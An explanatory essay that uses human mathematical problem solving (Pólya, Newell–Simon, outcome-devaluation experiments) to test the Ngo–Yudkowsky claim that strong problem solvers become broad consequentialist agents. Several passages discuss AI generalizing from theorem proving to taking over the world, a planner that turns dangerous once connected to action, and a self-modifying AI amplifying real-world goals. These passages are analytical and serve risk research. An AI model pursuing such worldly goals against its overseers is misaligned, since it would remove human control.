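# Human mathematical problem solving as a test of the claim that strong problem solving needs consequentialist cognition

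## The 2021 argument and its appeal to human mathematicians

Mathematical problem solving means getting from what a problem gives to what it asks for when no ready-made procedure will work. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1930s, partly to help teaching and partly because thinking is easier to study when the givens and the goal are explicit and other people can check the answer. Since 2021, human mathematicians have also figured in a debate about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). One side holds that a mind able to solve very hard problems will, by default, also have most of what it takes to pursue outcomes in the world, and it offers people as an example.

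Consequentialist cognition is thinking that selects actions or plans by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes. It is easily confused with goal-directed search and broad agency. Goal-directed search is trying steps and rejecting those that don't bring a stated goal closer, and that goal may lie entirely within a mathematical problem. Broad agency is pursuing outcomes in the world on one's own initiative, across many domains and over long periods. A chess program does goal-directed search without broad agency. Most of what follows concerns whether strong mathematics in people requires only goal-directed search or broad agency as well.

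### The exchange of September 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that machines much smarter than people would by default destroy humanity. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, takes the risk seriously but is less pessimistic. The two held a series of talks by text chat, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), published on 15 November, is the log of their first two sessions, held on 5 and 8 September. *2021 MIRI Conversations*, edited by Bensinger, collects the whole series, which several other researchers later joined. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo about these talks and about Ngo's report on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

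A chat log is an awkward source because people answer whatever they are asked. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted summaries to report that he "replied that" something was so, and not to present it as his main idea or key point. He repeated the request when Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, drafted a summary that opened with Yudkowsky's "main argument". *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces the draft and the correction, and Shah (2022) changed the wording to "His argument in this dialogue". The request is relevant to Yudkowsky's remarks on mathematics, which he made because Ngo kept asking about the subject. Someone with other doubts would have received different replies.

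Mathematics came up during a larger disagreement. Yudkowsky held that the first group to build a dangerous AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building an AGI that ends the world. Ngo suggested that the act might be progress in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He thought this looked more like solving intellectual problems than achieving outcomes in the world, and so less dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its makers call the task. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Later that day he said he had started with theorem proving because it seemed the clearer case.

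### Goals, handaxes and pattern recognition

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this case on 5 September, Ngo imagined a training process in which one system sets theorems and another tries to prove them. His intuition was that the prover could go far beyond human level without acquiring any goals about the real world. He cited OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as some evidence, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks yet showed very little agency.

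Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate was predictably biased, because someone who does not know what proving theorems takes will imagine the abilities involved as more separate than they are. He said that people prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about chipped handaxes and other humans, and that anyone who understood how they do it would find it more plausible that skill at proofs would generalize to making tools and manipulating people. He compared this to humans designing cars with a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that, because the two tasks have so much in common.

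On 8 September Yudkowsky sketched how the reuse might have come about. Selection for some early skill, perhaps chipping handaxes, raised intelligence until outwitting other humans became an advantage. Outwitting them required modelling them, and people could use the same ability to model themselves, which made human thought reflective and far more general. Natural selection never rewarded anyone for building a nuclear power plant, but on this account the genes it favoured for handaxes and scheming also enabled people to build one. Yudkowsky told this loosely and cited no studies, and he said he had had little luck explaining to Ngo or others what the shared machinery consists of. The reuse claim therefore came into the debate as a factual claim about people with an evolutionary story behind it, and psychology is the obvious place to check it.

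Ngo saw the opposite bias: when people don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, they tend to lump the abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the visual and auditory cortex, would be too quick to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear. Because ignorance can bias people in either direction, general arguments about it cannot settle how closely mathematics and agency are connected.

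Ngo thought that humans pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution ingrained deeply in us, and that a mind without them would be much safer and not much worse at recognizing patterns. Mathematics seemed to him much more a matter of pattern recognition than, say, running a company, which takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). He gave this as an impression, and it is not obviously right, since a mathematician who spends seven years on one theorem would seem to need all of these.

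Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo makes human mathematicians matter to the argument. He wrote that "Human math is very much about goals" and that "People want to prove subtheorems on the way to proving theorems." This is hard to dispute as a description of mathematical work, but it is an incomplete answer to Ngo because the two men were using the word "goal" for different things. Ngo was worried about standing drives that reach into the world, such as the wish for status or power. A subtheorem is a subgoal that lies entirely inside the mathematics, sought because it would help to prove the theorem. A person could have many goals of this kind and no interest in power. Yudkowsky's observation establishes goal-directed search, but the step from there to broad agency needs further support.

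Yudkowsky gave some of that support on 8 September, when he brought up John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory. Ngo had pointed out that real people deviate in many ways from the ideal consequentialist, and Yudkowsky answered that the deviations start to subside as people approach Einstein's level. He called von Neumann "a fairly reflective fellow" who helped to generalize the theory of utility functions, not a narrow specialist who never developed opinions about politics. The example shows that very great mathematical ability and worldly engagement can go together. But von Neumann is one man, and Yudkowsky picked him to make the point, so his case doesn't show how often people have one without the other.

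Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less when they returned to the subject in a later conversation. Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Programs with no general intelligence had mastered the board game Go a few years earlier. Yudkowsky also had the sense that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and he noted that programs had not yet mastered mathematics as they had Go. Ngo also described two pictures of scientific discovery. In one, scientists work with deliberate effort, choosing and testing hypotheses in a very goal-directed way. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight that come from pattern matching, largely cut off from the consequences of the insight in the world. Yudkowsky answered that the first picture is true and the second false. He said that flashes of insight come to people who were looking in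 nonrandom places, and that past success and failure train even pure intuition. Ngo granted that the effortful picture was probably truer of humans doing science, but he was unsure how far this was only because evolution had done so little to fit humans for it.

### The concession on formal theorem proving

Yudkowsky conceded more than once on 5 September that strong mathematics is possible without agency, and he gave two versions of this concession.

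Yudkowsky gave the earlier example with the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory whose proof is in dispute. If a machine-readable proof of one theorem only mildly out of human reach would save the world, he said, a plausible approach would be to build a "shallow mind" that memorized a great many patterns of proof through self-play. Such a system would never abstract mathematics as deeply as people do, but would make up for it with a broader memory and a deeper search. He was not sure that it would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. Ngo replied that he had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than humans and perhaps understands nothing else, a case the ABC example does not cover.

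The later version came right after the remark about subtheorems. Yudkowsky said that one might build a different kind of mathematician, whose inscrutable parts worked more like GPT-3. It would still need an outer framework to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself and that combines a trained network with an explicit search through possible moves. That framework might be powerful enough without being reflective. He therefore thought it plausible that a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic" would be much easier to build. Formality matters to this concession because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it. He added that such a system might still turn out not to be easier to build, but that his model did not imply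 this.

Yudkowsky conceded here that a machine might do goal-directed search without reflection or broad agency, at least in proving theorems. The machine he described still needs the search, because something has to steer it through the space of possible proofs.

He qualified the concession in several ways. He reminded Ngo that he was largely concerned with what happens first as AI develops, and much less with what is possible in principle. He thought that the likely descendants of current methods, if they became superhuman enough at almost any task, were extremely liable to generalize to taking over the world. Theorem proving would plausibly generalize this way more slowly, and at higher levels of skill. Science would be more dangerous, because a scientist must form hypotheses about the real world and often must plan experiments to tell them apart. He was also unsure where the border between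 mathematics and science lies, because the scientific problem of inferring the causes of sensory experience also appears in the way humans do mathematics and may be inseparable from it. He saw no way to save the world with a proof, so an AI that could only prove theorems would be of little use for that purpose, and he said that he would not actually know how to build even that one without killing everybody.

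### The appeal to humans in four steps

Yudkowsky never sets out the appeal to human mathematicians in the log as an argument with premises. The closest statement of it is a paragraph that Ngo wrote between the sessions to summarize Yudkowsky's view. Ngo wrote that mathematical research is a goal-oriented task that involves finding and pursuing instrumental subgoals, and that if brains that evolved to hunt on the savannah can quickly learn mathematics, then AIs trained on mathematics might quickly learn many other skills. Yudkowsky commented on that paragraph only to widen its opening claim. He wrote that, by default, there is a deep connection even between chipping handaxes and taking over the world, if one learns to chip them in a very general way, and that "intellectual" problems are nothing special in this respect.

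The four steps below are a reconstruction from these scattered remarks. The division and the wording are not Yudkowsky's, and he might well object to both.

1. Human mathematics is goal-directed search.
2. It draws on general abilities that people also use on tools and on one another.
3. In humans those abilities come together with broad agency.
4. What holds of humans in this respect probably holds of machines that become strong at mathematics.

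Spelling out the steps shows which parts of the argument can be tested. In the public discussion that followed, which Shah and Yudkowsky excerpt, Ngo complained that Yudkowsky's notion of consequentialism might not be well defined enough to yield any predictions, and he asked for an advance prediction that would show whether it was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Whether or not the abstract notion can meet that demand, observation could show the steps about people to be false.

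The remark about subtheorems almost directly implies that human mathematics is goal-directed search. The evidence for or against this claim is the record of what people do while solving problems, especially think-aloud protocols, which are transcripts of solvers saying what they are thinking. The flashes of insight that Ngo mentions are the natural objection. If the decisive ideas in mathematics arrive without search, the claim holds only for the routine parts of the work.

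The handaxe example depends on the claim about general abilities. That claim could be false even if mathematics consists entirely of search, because the search might use mental machinery specialized for numbers and shapes. The relevant evidence is whether people who are good at mathematics also tend to be good at practical or social reasoning, and whether these abilities use the same parts of the brain.

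Broad agency enters the argument only at the third step, which is the step the log supports least. Von Neumann is an illustration, and the evolutionary story explains why one species might have both strong problem solving and broad agency without showing that either needs the other. Ngo's account of emotions and rewards is a direct rival, in which the drives that make people pursue power are separate from their reasoning and could in principle be absent. Evidence on what keeps mathematicians working on a problem for years would help to decide between the two accounts, as would dissociations, cases in which a brain injury takes away one ability and leaves another.

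The step from human mathematicians to machines needs the word "probably" because Yudkowsky was describing a default and had already granted one exception. He also told Ngo that GPT-3 was very unlike anything natural selection built and, in a different context, warned him against counting on weird phenomena specific to humans to recur in AIs. That warning also applies to the appeal to human mathematicians, since the link between mathematical talent and worldly ambition might be such a phenomenon. Ngo thought it largely was, because of how humans evolved. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a write-up of 25 September 2021, starts from the observation that AI had already met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Evidence for the step to machines has to come from outside psychology, from comparing how evolution and training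 shape a mind and from the behaviour of AI systems that do mathematics.

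## What counts as consequentialist cognition

Consequentialist cognition selects options by their predicted outcomes. This requires a set of options, a prediction of the result of each, and a ranking of the results. If r(x) is the predicted result of option x, and s gives each result a score, the thinker is looking for an x that makes s(r(x)) high. In the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes the same structure as a search for inputs that score high when one function computes their results and another rates those results.

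Some problems can be solved without consequentialist cognition. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, gives the example of multiplying large numbers in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023), her explanation of a model of AI risk that she took mainly from Yudkowsky. The schoolbook method fixes every step, so someone using it doesn't compare steps by where they would lead, whereas a chess player choosing a move does. There are also many intermediate cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI* treats consequentialism as a continuum, with GPT-3 at the bottom and, at the top, algorithms that predict consequences very well and select on nothing else.

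The definition leaves open whether the results lie inside a mathematical problem or out in the world, and whether the ranking happens at the moment of choice or happened earlier, while the thinker was learning. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky depends on one of these two questions.

### Four senses for a mathematician

In the narrowest sense, consequentialist cognition is goal-directed search, where the options are steps in a problem and the results are positions within it. We can test for it by keeping the givens the same and changing the goal. If a solver knows two sides of a triangle and the angle between them, the area can be found with a short sine formula and the third side with the cosine rule. A solver who is searching toward the goal will work differently on the two problems from the first line, while one who works out the same quantities regardless of the goal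 is following a routine.

A mathematician also chooses what to think about next, such as whether to try a small case, look for a counterexample or recheck a doubtful step. Decisions about which approach to take, when to check it and when to drop it are called control. Here the options are thoughts, and a thought ranks high if it is likely to be useful. To test for this kind of choice, an experimenter could change the prospects of one line of thought while keeping the goal the same. For example, the experimenter could tell the solver that an able colleague spent a month on the approach and got nowhere, or cut the time available from a week to an hour. A solver who chooses thoughts for their likely usefulness will often switch before the approach has failed.

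Search and control describe how someone works on a problem, but not why. Wanting to solve it means ranking the solution above other uses of one's time, and persisting means continuing to do so when the work goes badly. One test is to remove the payment or deadline and see whether the person returns to the problem the next day without prompting. Offering to show them the solution tests whether they want to know the answer or to find it themselves. Soares later argued that ability at long tasks and wanting go together, which would make this sense of consequentialist cognition hard to separate from skill.

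Evidence of broad agency has to come from outside the mathematics. People with broad agency start projects that nobody assigned, in unrelated parts of life, and find another way when the obvious one fails. A mathematician who fights to save her department, stands for the city council and reorganizes her family's finances meets this standard, but one who solves every problem his supervisor gives him and lets his unpaid bills pile up does not.

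In principle, people can have some of these and lack others. A bored exam candidate may search well and control her thinking well without wanting to solve anything. An amateur who has spent thirty years trying to square the circle, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882, is very persistent but has very little control.

### The psychologists' test of goal-directed action

Psychologists met a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may be pressing because pressing brings food, or only because training made the movement a habit. Many researchers have adopted a criterion proposed by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* sets out. An action is goal-directed if it is based on both knowledge of what it causes and the present value of that outcome. *Motivational Control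 of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) examined how states such as hunger and thirst control such actions.

Outcome devaluation experiments test whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then made them dislike the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and gave them back the lever, which now delivered nothing. Animals that had not been trained far beyond learning the task pressed less. Because no reward arrived during the test, they could not have learned then that pressing led to something they disliked. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the reward.

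Contingency degradation tests whether an animal's behavior depends on the causal link between its action and the reward. The experimenter starts giving the reward whether or not the animal acts, and the animal then acts less often, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. Researchers measure the link as ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|~A), the probability of the outcome given the action minus its probability without the action. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses this measure with human participants. If pressing brings food half the time and not pressing never does, ΔP is 0.5. If food then starts arriving half the time without pressing too, ΔP falls to zero and a goal-directed agent should stop pressing.

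*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a human version of the devaluation test in which people learned that tilting a vending machine one way produced chocolates and the other way produced crackers. They then learned, for example, that cockroaches had got into the chocolates. In the variant in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, the experimenters simply tell participants that one snack is now worth fewer credits, and participants choose without seeing what comes out. Choices count as goal-directed if people clearly prefer the side whose snack has kept its value.

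A teacher can test whether a student does exercises for marks by devaluing the outcome, announcing that marks no longer count, or by breaking the link between handing in work and getting marks, giving everyone full marks regardless. A student who then stops was working for marks, but one who carries on may be acting from habit, or may enjoy the exercises or want to learn the method. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that it is not straightforward to demonstrate that an action is a habit. In this example, the difficulty is that the teacher may have devalued the wrong outcome.

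The steps inside an exercise need a separate test, because whether an action is goal-directed doesn't settle whether the smaller actions within it are. Suppose weeks of drill have taught the student to factorize every quadratic expression. If the teacher now asks for the value of x² + 5x + 6 when x is 0, factorizing is pointless, because substituting 0 gives 6 immediately. A student who begins by writing (x + 2)(x + 3) resembles an animal that has trained on the lever for too long, even though the same student may have sat down to do the exercises in a goal-directed way.

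Suppose a research mathematician is trying to prove a lemma as a step toward a larger theorem. If someone finds a counterexample to the theorem, or the lemma turns out to be true but too weak to help, she should put the lemma aside unless it interests her for its own sake. If a rival publishes a proof of the theorem, some mathematicians would move to a new problem and others would look for a better proof. Both groups would be responding to outcomes, but those who moved on valued being first, while those who kept working valued understanding why the theorem is true.

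The test is easy enough that rats pass it. Passing can show that a predicted outcome governs an action, which is good evidence of consequentialist cognition in a local form. It doesn't show how much of the world that outcome involves, or how many other outcomes the creature pursues. Mathematicians could therefore pass the test every working day without giving any evidence of broad agency.

### Whether the consequentialism lies in the work

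Yudkowsky uses the word differently from the definition above, which is about thinking. Ngo had asked him why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, just as the visual cortex is about the objects it recognizes. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because the consequentialism is in "the work you're trying to do" and not in the system that does it. A plan is a path through time to an outcome. Very few of the things one could do end in a working bridge, and anything that picks out one of those few has done the work of selection, whatever its method. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that produces such plans without any thought, and whose output would therefore be as consequentialist as an engineer's.

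If Yudkowsky is right, no fact about human minds can refute the claim. Even if psychologists found that great mathematicians never compare alternatives and that proofs simply occur to them, he could accept this. He could reply that valid proofs of a hard theorem are a tiny fraction of the possible strings of symbols, so something in the person or their training must have found one. He had already said that people contain only fragments of consequentialism, and that what they do works only to the extent that these fragments approximate the real thing. On this view, untidy human thinking is expected and is not a counterexample.

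Psychologists can still find out whether the mental processes that find proofs also find ways to raise money or win an election. That question matters most because, on its own, the claim about work is easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator picks one number out of a vast range each time it multiplies, and nobody considers it dangerous. Yudkowsky's answer to such cases was that the danger depends on how hard a system has to work to find a plan. A one-line program that prints an instruction to save the world is safe because the plan took no effort to find.

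Even a hard proof differs from a plan, because it leads from premises to a conclusion and succeeds if its steps are valid, whatever happens in the world afterwards. Yudkowsky himself said that pure mathematics, when it does not describe earthly objects, lacks structural properties that other problems have. The claim about work therefore shows at most that hard mathematics takes strong search. Whether a mathematician or machine could apply that search to problems in the world depends on the individual mathematician or machine.

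### Four hard cases from the log

Ngo offered the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that he would call pattern recognition. Yudkowsky agreed and added that no animal is just a visual cortex. He suspected that later stages of vision involve a search through hypotheses about what could be producing the scene, with more plausible ones scoring higher. This search ranks guesses about what is there, whereas consequentialist cognition ranks the results of actions. Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction when he said that the visual cortex has an epistemic nature and not a planning one. A mathematician who sees at a glance that an expression is a difference of two squares is also recognizing a pattern. The recognition becomes part of consequentialist cognition when she uses it to choose a step.

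For a cat catching a mouse, the question is when the ranking happened. Yudkowsky called the cat "a baby consequentialist" because it ends up with the mouse from many different starting points, but he doubted that it imagines and compares alternative pounces. On his account, a miss leads to small adjustments all over the cat's brain, and the next pounce comes from something like looking up a pattern. All the patterns lead toward catching the mouse because past hits and misses shaped them. He distinguished this kind of learning from search through visualized plans, which people do far more of. His distinction is close to the one psychologists draw between habit and goal-directed action. An experimenter could make a cat averse to mice and see whether it still pounced. If it did, the pounce would probably be a habit and fall outside a definition based on thinking, although Yudkowsky would still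 count catching mice as consequentialist work. The drilled student's factorizing would be classified the same way.

Ngo imagined writing a poem line by line, planning only a few words at a time and considering only a couple of possibilities, yet ending up with a long and highly optimized whole. He asked whether that was a central example of planning. Yudkowsky replied that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that a strong search is dangerous whatever its details, but he said little about the poet. By the definition used here, choosing a word for its predicted effect on the line is consequentialist cognition over a very short range. To test for a longer range, one could tell the poet what the last line must be before the poet writes the first. If the opening changes, the poet is planning the whole poem. Mathematicians sometimes write proofs in the way Ngo described, so a hundred-page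 proof is not good evidence that its author saw a hundred pages ahead.

Ngo's last case, which came closest to his real worry, was a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and produces a plan. He thought such a system makes consequentialist plans but differs from an agent trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that the system might be noticeably less dangerous, but said training might not produce it even if its makers aimed for it. He added that if someone gave the planner a description of the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous kind of system with no internal change. Soares pointed out that a planner that only describes plans still differs from one that carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference was one line of code outside the planner.

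Ngo's planner has search, and perhaps control, but no wish to act and no broad agency. In that respect it seems like the purely mathematical mind that Ngo was considering on 5 September. But the planner already handles causes, obstacles and people, so a description of the actual world is just one more input for it. A mind that could search only among proofs would have no use for such a description. Yudkowsky's reply about the planner therefore applies to a mathematician only if the mathematical search runs on machinery that can also handle the world.

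### Fermat's last theorem as a test case

Taylor used Fermat's last theorem to argue that consequentialism helps with hard problems even when nobody judges the solution by its effects. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in the 1630s, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

Many problems, such as fixing a sink, are solved by bringing about a result in the world, but a formal proof only has to satisfy the rules of the proof system. Taylor argued that human mathematicians nevertheless weigh consequences when they look for such a proof. They consider how thinking certain thoughts will help them, and whether material acts, such as writing things down or talking to other mathematicians, will help produce a proof. She thought that an AI might not need the material acts, but that at some level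 of difficulty it would perform better if it planned which thoughts were likely to be fruitful. In the terms used above, she predicted control in any strong enough prover and left broad agency open. She was less confident that such a system would also model the real world, and she called the further step, in which it comes to care about the world, somewhat speculative.

One objection is that a prover can choose its thoughts well without predicting what they will lead to. Long experience may have left it with a ranking of promising moves that it applies on sight, much as the cat applies its adjusted patterns. Experienced mathematicians often speak of a feel for the right approach, which might be such a ranking. Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two possibilities. An experimenter could accept any proof at first, then ask for the shortest one halfway through the work. A prover that predicts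 where its thoughts will lead should change its preferences at once, while one that relies on a trained ranking should change them only after new experience. Taylor's claim about performance may well be true, but we can't infer from it which kind of prover to expect.

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, written at MIRI, Barnett and Gillen (2024) define a hard task as one that has a huge search space and few solutions, that people can specify only by its outcome, and that presents new and varied obstacles. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's last theorem. They argue that an AI capable of such tasks will behave approximately as a consequentialist. Nobody can plan a response to every obstacle in advance, because there are far too many and some are of kinds nobody has met. It is much more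 efficient to store the desired outcome and compute a response when an obstacle appears. A system that keeps reaching the outcome this way is well described as choosing actions to achieve it.

Barnett and Gillen also give a formal definition. A goal is consequentialist if

MI(actions; success | later state) ≤ ε,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. In words, once you know how things ended up, knowing what the agent did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. Proving a theorem fits, because anyone can check the finished proof without knowing how the prover found it. A rule against looking up the answer does not fit, because the finished proof doesn't reveal whether the student obeyed. Barnett and Gillen allow that a powerful AI may follow rules of this sort as well as pursue outcomes, and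 they claim only that its pursuit of outcomes will be good enough for hard tasks. Yudkowsky may not need more than this either. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 2*, a later post on alignment, could find no place where he says that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes.

Barnett and Gillen's argument is weaker for mathematics because the range of obstacles is narrower. They reason that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". The obstacles in the Manhattan Project included metals, factories and people, while most of those between a mathematician and a proof are mathematical. By the same reasoning, a strong prover should handle new mathematical obstacles, but little follows about how it would handle anything else. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, under *Without fundamental advances misalignment and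 catastrophe*, one commenter objected that even knowledge of the real world need not lead an AI to form goals about it. The commenter made an exception for an AI that modifies itself, because a slight tendency toward some real-world goal would then direct the modifications and grow stronger. Studying human mathematicians can't settle this point, since they had goals about the world long before they learned any mathematics.

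## Pólya's heuristics as goal-directed steps

If human mathematics is goal-directed search, then the advice mathematicians give to learners should consist largely of ways to use the goal. The best-known advice of this kind comes from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a book about heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a solution that don't guarantee success. Most later summaries follow the second edition, published in 1957.

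Pólya divides problem solving into four phases: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. In one of his classroom examples, the solver must find the diagonal of a rectangular box from its length a, width b and height c. To understand the problem, the solver names the unknown (the diagonal, x), the data (a, b and c) and the condition that connects them.

Pólya advises devising a plan by looking at the unknown and trying to remember a familiar problem with a similar unknown. Here the unknown, x, is a length, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the longest side of a right triangle. So the solver looks for a right triangle with x as its longest side, and finds one whose shorter sides are the diagonal of the box's floor and the height c. The floor diagonal, y, is also unknown, so the solver first has to find y, which Pólya calls an auxiliary problem.

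Carrying out the plan gives y² = a² + b² and then x² = a² + b² + c². Looking back, the solver checks that the formula uses all the data and that it gives the diagonal of a rectangle when c is 0. Pólya also recommends asking whether the result or the method would work for another problem.

The solver wanted y only because it would help to find x, just as people want subtheorems to help prove theorems. Someone finding the volume of the same box would have no reason to draw the triangle.

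### Heuristics with and without the goal

Some of Pólya's heuristics refer to the goal. A solver must know what is being sought to look at the unknown, work backwards from it or set up an auxiliary problem to reach it. Other heuristics don't refer to the goal, and a solver can draw a figure, vary the data or generalize the problem without considering it, as a child does when playing with triangles for fun.

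The division is less clear in practice. Pólya suggests varying the data, or even the unknown, to bring the two nearer to each other, and that use of the heuristic depends on the goal. Generalizing can also serve the goal even when it seems to lead away from it. Suppose someone wants to prove by induction that 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 1. Knowing that the sum so far is less than 1 doesn't help, because the next term might push it over. But the stronger claim that the sum is at most 1 − 1/n can be proved this way, because the next term, 1/(n+1)², is smaller than the difference between 1/n and 1/(n+1). The solver proves more than the goal requires because the original claim is too weak an assumption for the induction step.

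So we can't tell whether a solver is searching toward a goal just from whether the heuristic they use mentions it. The test is again whether the solver would have chosen differently if the goal had been different.

### The water problem

Pólya explains working backwards, a method he traces to the ancient Greeks, with a puzzle. You are at a river with two unmarked vessels that hold 9 and 4 quarts, and you have to bring back exactly 6 quarts. Pólya starts from the required 6 quarts and works backwards, whereas many people start by pouring water back and forth to see what amounts turn up.

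The large vessel would hold 6 quarts if someone poured exactly 3 out of a full 9. That is possible if the small vessel already holds 1 quart, because it then has room for only 3 more. The problem is now to get 1 quart into the small vessel. Since 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, you can fill the large vessel, use the small one to remove 4 quarts twice, and pour the remaining quart into the small vessel. The backward reasoning ends with this step, and the actual pouring starts from it.

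| Move | Large vessel | Small vessel | What the move is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the large vessel | 9 | 0 | The 9 in 9 − 4 − 4 |
| 2. Fill the small vessel from the large | 5 | 4 | Taking away the first 4 |
| 3. Empty the small vessel | 5 | 0 | Making room for the second 4 |
| 4. Fill the small vessel from the large | 1 | 4 | Taking away the second 4, which leaves 1 |
| 5. Empty the small vessel | 1 | 0 | Making room for the 1 |
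| 6. Pour the 1 quart into the small vessel | 0 | 1 | Leaving room for exactly 3 |
| 7. Fill the large vessel | 9 | 1 | A full 9 from which to take the 3 |
| 8. Fill the small vessel from the large | 6 | 4 | Taking away 3, which leaves 6 |

The solver chooses all eight moves to reach the goal. The last two reach it directly, because 6 is 9 − 3, and the first six reach the subgoal of having 1 quart in the small vessel. After move 2 the large vessel holds 5 quarts, only one short of the target, but the plan then reduces that to 1 and then to nothing. A solver who judged each position by how close the amount was to 6 would probably have stopped at 5 and tried to find one more quart.

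However, the finished sequence doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about the goal. A fixed routine produces the same eight moves: fill the large vessel whenever it is empty, empty the small one whenever it is full, and otherwise pour from large to small. Someone following this routine would only need to notice when the large vessel held 6 quarts. We can tell the two solvers apart by changing the target to 8 quarts. The goal-directed solver works backwards from 8 to 4 + 4, fills the small vessel first, and has 8 quarts in the large one after four moves, while the routine takes twenty.

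### Problem spaces and means–ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this sort of reasoning into a general theory, which they set out in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. They treated solving a problem as a search through a problem space, which consists of the states a solver can reach from the givens and the moves that link them (described in NMOER's open textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*).

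In the water problem, a state is the pair of amounts in the two vessels, starting at (0, 0). There are six kinds of move: filling either vessel, emptying either vessel, and pouring either one into the other. Every move leaves at least one vessel full or empty, so only 26 of the 50 pairs of whole numbers can occur, and a patient person could check them all. Proofs are different, because a prover with ten possible moves at each point has ten billion ten-step sequences to choose from and needs some way to decide which ones to try.

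Means–ends analysis is one way to decide. It goes as follows.

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference between them.
2. Choose a move that tends to reduce that difference.
3. If the move is possible, make it and compare again.
4. If it is not possible, take as a subgoal a state in which it would be, and apply the same procedure to the subgoal.
5. If the subgoal is no easier than the problem it was supposed to help with, drop it and choose another move.

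Pólya's solution fits this description. A full large vessel holds 3 quarts more than the goal, and pouring into a small vessel with room for 3 would remove the excess. That move isn't possible at the start, because the small vessel is empty and has room for 4, so getting 1 quart into it becomes the subgoal. But the method depends on noticing the right difference. If the solver compares the goal with 5 quarts instead, 1 quart is missing, and no available move adds exactly 1.

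### Programs that search

Newell and Simon, with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, built programs that worked on these principles. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 looked for proofs of theorems in elementary logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, it used a small set of heuristics instead of trying every possible proof. One of its methods was to work backwards. To prove B, it searched for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported that it had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it.

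Its successor was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). GPS kept the search method separate from the facts of any particular task, so the same program could work on different kinds of problem. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of GPS turning "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" by applying rules of logic. The trace lists each goal the program set on the way to the solution.

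GPS began by comparing the two expressions and found their main parts in opposite orders. It applied the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and", which gave "(if not P then Q) and R". It then compared the left-hand parts, "if not P then Q" and "Q or P". The first rule it selected to remove this difference did not apply to the expression as it stood. GPS rejected the subgoal of making the rule apply because that would have been no easier than removing the difference. Another rule turned the "if" into an "or" and gave "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q completed the transformation. The trace has sixteen numbered goals.

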